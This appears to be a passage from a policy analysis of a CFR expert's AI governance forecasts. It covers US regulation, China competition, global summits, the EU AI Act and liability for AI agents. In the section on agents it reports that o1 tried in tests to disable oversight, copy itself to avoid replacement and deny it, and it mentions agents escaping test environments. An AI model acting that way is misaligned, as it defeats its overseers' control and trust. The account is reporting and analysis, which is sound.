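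Duffy's statement is therefore right if governing AI means making lasting rules that bind companies. It is too simple as a description of federal power, because the government can take two leading models offline. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) are more exact in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, where they say that Washington is trying to regulate frontier AI with quick fixes and with laws written for other industries and purposes. They want Congress to create an expert agency.

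That may take a while. Baird (2026) wrote in October, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, that Congress and the president were far from agreement on the government's role. After the midterms, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the new Congress wanted strict rules, but that the president preferred a light touch and could veto them. Until one side gives way, Duffy's advice to start with the states looks sensible, despite the risk of preemption.

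### What would it mean to beat China?

Duffy said there is no consensus on what race the United States is running or where the finish line is, and suggested that students ask around to check. She expects each country to do better in some areas, with no outright winner, and is troubled that "we're losing to ourselves". She gave no examples, but the research cuts and State Department firings she criticised in 2025 would fit.

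Duffy had herself called the competition a race in May 2025, when she and Elbaum wrote that China and the United States seemed nearly tied in "the race for geopolitical primacy in AI". Her later view is close to Brandt's in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. Brandt compared the competition to a decathlon. She wrote that it continues in several fields at once, including the most advanced models, military adoption and international norms, whereas a race ends at a single moment and the margin does not matter.

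Duffy nevertheless thinks American leadership is essential. She wants AI systems around the world to reflect due process, accountability and fairness, and says technology from authoritarian countries is not generally designed to do so. Without those values, AI would make it easier for governments to control citizens than for citizens to control governments.

But whether a system protects due process depends only partly on where it was made. Much also depends on who buys it and what the law lets them do. Duffy gave American police use of facial recognition as one example of a question that states still have to decide. To spread due process through its technology, the United States needs rules that secure due process at home, and she had just told the students that the federal government had not taken on that job.

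Her colleague Chris McGuire puts more weight on slowing China down. In the January collection, he called export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment the only American tool capable of doing this, and credited them with helping US companies gain a seven-month lead. He thought the administration's decision to let China buy more powerful chips could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he combines seeking the largest possible lead over China with safety regulation at home.

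Duffy mentioned export controls on the 2024 podcast as one of the things the executive branch was doing, but did not say whether she favoured them. Her support for full-stack export does not reveal a position either, because someone could support both that and strict controls. Rush Doshi explained in the Action Plan collection that people who want to sell American chips to China argue that China will otherwise replace them with Huawei's. Opponents reply that Huawei's chips are not good enough, and that America should export the full stack instead of parts that a rival can use to build its own. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt, not Duffy, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article about what it meant for the rivalry.

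Duffy's program, LEAD AI, focuses on how people use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lead AI* page opens with the claim that "AI deployment is foreign policy", meaning that when companies and governments choose which systems to build, buy and use, they also affect the strength of democracies and the balance of power between countries for decades. The program studies what trustworthy use looks like in practice and whether it could set American AI apart from its competitors. Its funders include the Hewlett Foundation, which also helped pay for Duffy's earlier task force.

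Nguyen makes the commercial case for this idea in *Assuring Intelligence*. A hospital or bank that buys AI needs evidence that the system is safe, and buyers in Europe and other allied markets put little trust in Chinese state certification. Independent American testing could win their business, much as American aviation safety standards spread because foreign airlines' insurers and partners demanded them. Nguyen expects purchases over the next three years to create dependencies that last a generation.

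Adam Segal, who directs CFR's digital policy program, is more cautious about how much Washington can steer AI adoption abroad. He wrote in the January collection that most of it will depend on decisions by individual firms and on whether a model works with local systems for payments, identification and privacy. Nguyen accepts that Chinese AI does well where buyers care most about cost and there is little regulation. That probably describes many of the poorer countries that Duffy says America neglected while Huawei was connecting them. A reputation for trustworthy AI may therefore persuade a German hospital long before it persuades a ministry in a country that can barely afford the cheaper Chinese system.

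## What does she expect from AI summits and diverging national laws?

Duffy expects governments to find AI laws harder to enforce than to write. She also expects countries to disagree about who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm, and she thinks investment could flow to places with the loosest rules. On a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, she said a UN treaty and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced voluntary principles for AI developers, would be important, but that the United States had other ways to influence how the world governs AI.

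### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first global AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The British government limited it to the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, and long-term risks got most of the attention. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that few details were available.

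The agenda widened at Seoul in 2024, and the mood changed in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025)). The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than sixty countries signed a joint statement but the United States did not. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI complained of "boosterism".

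Delegates from more than a hundred countries met in New Delhi in February 2026 for the first of these summits held in the Global South (IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). By then the main subjects were AI adoption and economic development. The United States endorsed the closing declaration, which Brookings (2026) took as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global institutions.

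Three months after the Bletchley summit, the podcast host asked Duffy where the international debate stood. She described the Chinese, European and American approaches and did not mention the summit. Her advice in the same interview about helping poorer countries is much closer to the agenda of the New Delhi summit than to Bletchley's.

She would not want the safety agenda to disappear, though. On the *Lawfare Daily* podcast in August 2026 (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), she said states have traditionally agreed to govern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons together because the dangers are so great, and that parts of AI will need the same treatment. Other parts, such as a small model for a minority language, call for a more open and democratic process. A summit about adoption serves that process better than it serves joint control of the most dangerous uses.

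On the same podcast, she said allies might reject an American testing body designed only by the US government and leading US companies. It might produce a sound technical standard, she said, but other countries would not trust it because it would not reflect their concerns. She also thought the White House would prefer an industry-friendly model to one that relied on international cooperation, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal, which borrowed from nuclear governance.

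Her colleague Michael Horowitz had predicted in January that large binding agreements were unlikely in 2026 and that the practical work would happen in standards bodies (McGuire and colleagues). New Delhi's voluntary declaration fits that prediction. It also means that most enforceable rules are national or European ones, the subject of Duffy's own contribution to the same collection.

### Two tracks, no map

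In her January 12, 2026 essay, "Governing AI Systems in 2026: Two Tracks, No Map", Duffy predicted that policy debates would swing between the messy work of applying new rules and increasingly urgent arguments about autonomous systems. She expected AI to face "serious enforcement for the first time" and named five laws.

| Law | What Duffy expected in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk uses take full effect in August | EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
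| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | Enforceable from January 1 | Took effect on time |
| Illinois employment law | Employers disclose AI-driven decisions from January | Took effect on time |
| Colorado AI Act | In force in June | Legislators replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Companies label AI content by August | Start date of August 2, which legislators had already moved back from January |

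The European and Colorado laws were the two most ambitious on her list, and both were delayed. In the EU, high-risk uses include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers of such systems have to assess risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission proposed the EU delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Duffy's essay, published two months later, did not mention the proposal. Even under the old timetable, the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, did not apply until 2027, so "full effect" in August was not quite accurate.

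She also cited the wrong fine. The maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover applies to practices the EU bans outright, such as social scoring. The limit for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent.

These mistakes matter to a company planning its year, but the delays support her larger claim that implementing technology policy is "devilishly difficult". Legal challenges also make it difficult, as in Colorado. The state's original act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case as part of the federal campaign against state AI laws.

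China's law took effect on time, but it is a weaker example of enforcement than it looks. Its new article on AI mainly commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. More specific duties are in other regulations, one of which has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. That requirement makes Duffy's contrast between Chinese state oversight and "individual transparency" too simple.

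Serious European enforcement may still come through rules for general-purpose models that her essay left out. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over the agents that escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such testing. If the investigations go ahead, the first major case under the AI Act could be about an autonomous system, which would merge Duffy's two debates.

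In 2024, she expected the EU's rules to matter far beyond Europe. She described the AI Act as part of a long pattern of European laws that focus on rights and risk, including the data protection law behind the cookie notices on websites. Because the European market is so large, she said, such laws change what companies invest in and report on everywhere. She called the difference between Europe and the United States a "healthy tension". By postponing the high-risk rules, the EU made a partial concession to their critics and delayed the worldwide effect she expected from them.

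### Who answers for an AI agent?

Duffy's other debate was about autonomy, and she gave two examples of why it was no longer theoretical. She wrote that in safety testing, OpenAI's o1 model had tried to disable its oversight and copy itself to avoid replacement, then denied its actions in 99 percent of confrontations. In the original evaluation, by Apollo Research, the model made these attempts in only a few percent of runs, in scenarios that pushed it to pursue its goal. Her other example was a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on their own.

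She concluded that "the edge cases of 2025 won't remain edge cases for long". This was her best prediction of the year, and the escapes at Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it within months.

She then asked whether agents should be "legal actors" with duties or "legal persons" with rights. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A legislature could require agents to refuse illegal instructions without allowing them to own property or sue anyone. Corporations have both duties and rights, but they usually also have assets that a court can seize and human directors it can question. An agent has neither, so a victim who could sue only the agent might win and collect nothing, while the company that deployed it escaped liability.

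Courts and legislatures have mostly avoided this by holding people and companies responsible. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about fares, and in 2024 the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred anyone sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Duffy left that law off her list, although it answers part of her question more directly than any of the five she chose.

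Europe has moved less steadily. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. But a revised product liability directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

One company may train a model, another may turn it into an agent, and a customer may give the agent a careless instruction. How to divide any resulting loss among the three remains unsettled, and it may be hard to prove whose mistake caused it. Giving the agent rights or duties would not resolve that.

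Duffy thought 2026 "may be a banner year" for American lawsuits and legislation on legal personhood for AI. The legislation aimed to rule personhood out. Idaho and Utah had already passed such laws, and an Ohio bill from 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry or own property. Legislators in Oklahoma and Missouri took up similar ideas in 2026. There was less activity in the courts. In March, the Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a copyright for a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. That left in place a ruling that an author must be human, but nobody in the case was seeking general legal rights for the machine.

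She made a bolder prediction about model welfare, the question of whether AI models could have interests that deserve moral consideration. She wrote that it would be "to 2026 what Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI, was to 2025", meaning the theoretical idea that AI companies would push to the top of the agenda. She did not say how to judge whether the prediction had come true. Ten days after her essay, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that discusses whether Claude might have moral status. State legislators had also taken up the question, in the bills declaring AI nonsentient.

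But model welfare did not become the idea of the year. By autumn, the public argument was mainly about superintelligence and control, and September's White House accord was also about superintelligence. Duffy had said that companies would promote both concepts, but she mistakenly emphasised model welfare.

Model welfare and legal personhood are also more separate than her essay suggests. Nobody thinks a corporation is conscious, yet it is a legal person. A government could protect a conscious model from mistreatment, as it protects animals, without letting it sign contracts. Duffy notes that other societies may start from different ideas, such as collective or spiritual ones, but gives no example.

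### Would permissive countries pull ahead?

Duffy's essay suggested that if countries cannot agree on rules, governments with permissive ones could attract investment in AI agents and speed up their use, much as offshore financial centres attract capital with light regulation. She also suggested that China's state-centred system might be better at deploying agents on a large scale than the EU's rights-based one, which would give Beijing more influence over how other countries use AI. She did not explain why, but presumably Chinese officials could order a hospital network or a port to adopt agents and decide for themselves who pays for mistakes, while a European operator would first have to satisfy regulators and might then face lawsuits.

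For this to work, legal risk must weigh heavily in a company's choice of location, compared with chips, electricity, engineers and customers. The company must also be able to benefit from the loose rules without losing access to stricter markets, and China's leaders must want agents to act freely throughout the economy.

The comparison with offshore finance is weakest on access to markets. A German can keep money in the Cayman Islands without ever using it in Germany, but an agent that books, pays and negotiates for a German customer affects people in Germany, who can complain to German regulators and courts wherever its developer is based. The AI Act applies to foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU. Duffy made a version of this argument in 2024, when she said that Europe's market gave its rules global force, but she did not reconcile it with her new argument.

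Clear liability can also encourage adoption. A business will hesitate to let an agent spend its money if nobody will compensate the business for the agent's mistakes.

Her argument is stronger for domestic activity. A company might test risky agents in a permissive country, or a government might use them in its own offices, without involving any foreign customers. China's domestic market is so large that its companies could learn a great deal before selling anything abroad.

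It is less certain that China's leaders want that much autonomy. In March 2026, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to businesses building on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. At about the same time, authorities warned state agencies and banks against installing it on office computers. A strong state can spread agents quickly and restrict them just as quickly when they threaten its control over information. Duffy had reason to consider such restrictions, since she had said in 2024 that China was regulating its models strongly.

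She ended by asking which governance models would "fill the vacuum while democracies deliberate". Other specialists seem to see a vacuum too. In a CFR survey, 350 experts were split over where AI is heading, but nearly all agreed that nobody is steering it. According to the survey's summary, AI companies have the most power and expertise and are so far not accountable to governments or the public. By that account, companies are filling the vacuum sooner than either Beijing or an offshore haven.

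### How did her forecast for 2024 do?

Duffy and her research associate Kyle Fendorf had made an earlier forecast in December 2023 for *Visualizing 2024*, a collection by Duffy, Liu and colleagues. They wrote that several developments together might greatly increase threats to elections in 2024. They named generative AI, partisan attacks on disinformation researchers, the growing number of online platforms, and an American election that would draw attention and money away from elections in other countries. They also said that China, Iran and Russia were expanding their influence operations.

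Duffy and Fendorf used Meta's disclosures of networks of fake accounts that try to manipulate public debate as evidence. The company had reported more than two hundred since 2017, or roughly thirty a year. In December 2024, Meta said it had removed about twenty new covert operations that year, so 2024 was not unusually bad by that measure. It also said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated during major elections.

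Meta can count only what it finds on its own services, however, and a major case that year happened mainly on TikTok. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated online campaign for Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had come first. Officials suspected Russia was behind the campaign. Duffy and Fendorf had warned about foreign influence and the spread of platforms, and the case supports both warnings, but it doesn't show that generative AI was decisive.

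Duffy and Fendorf were also right about the researchers. They had asked for closer contact between companies, researchers and governments, but there was less of it. Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory, a leading centre for studying election rumours, in mid-2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. That August, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to see what was spreading on Facebook.

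Duffy's 2025 articles on research funding and the AI Action Plan responded to White House proposals and made few predictions about the year ahead. In her forecasts for 2024 and 2026, she identified the institutions under strain, researchers in one and regulators in the other, but was less reliable about which new technical idea would dominate the year. She was also more cautious in the 2024 forecast, where her phrase "may be supercharged" is harder to disprove than a prediction about whether a law will take effect in August.
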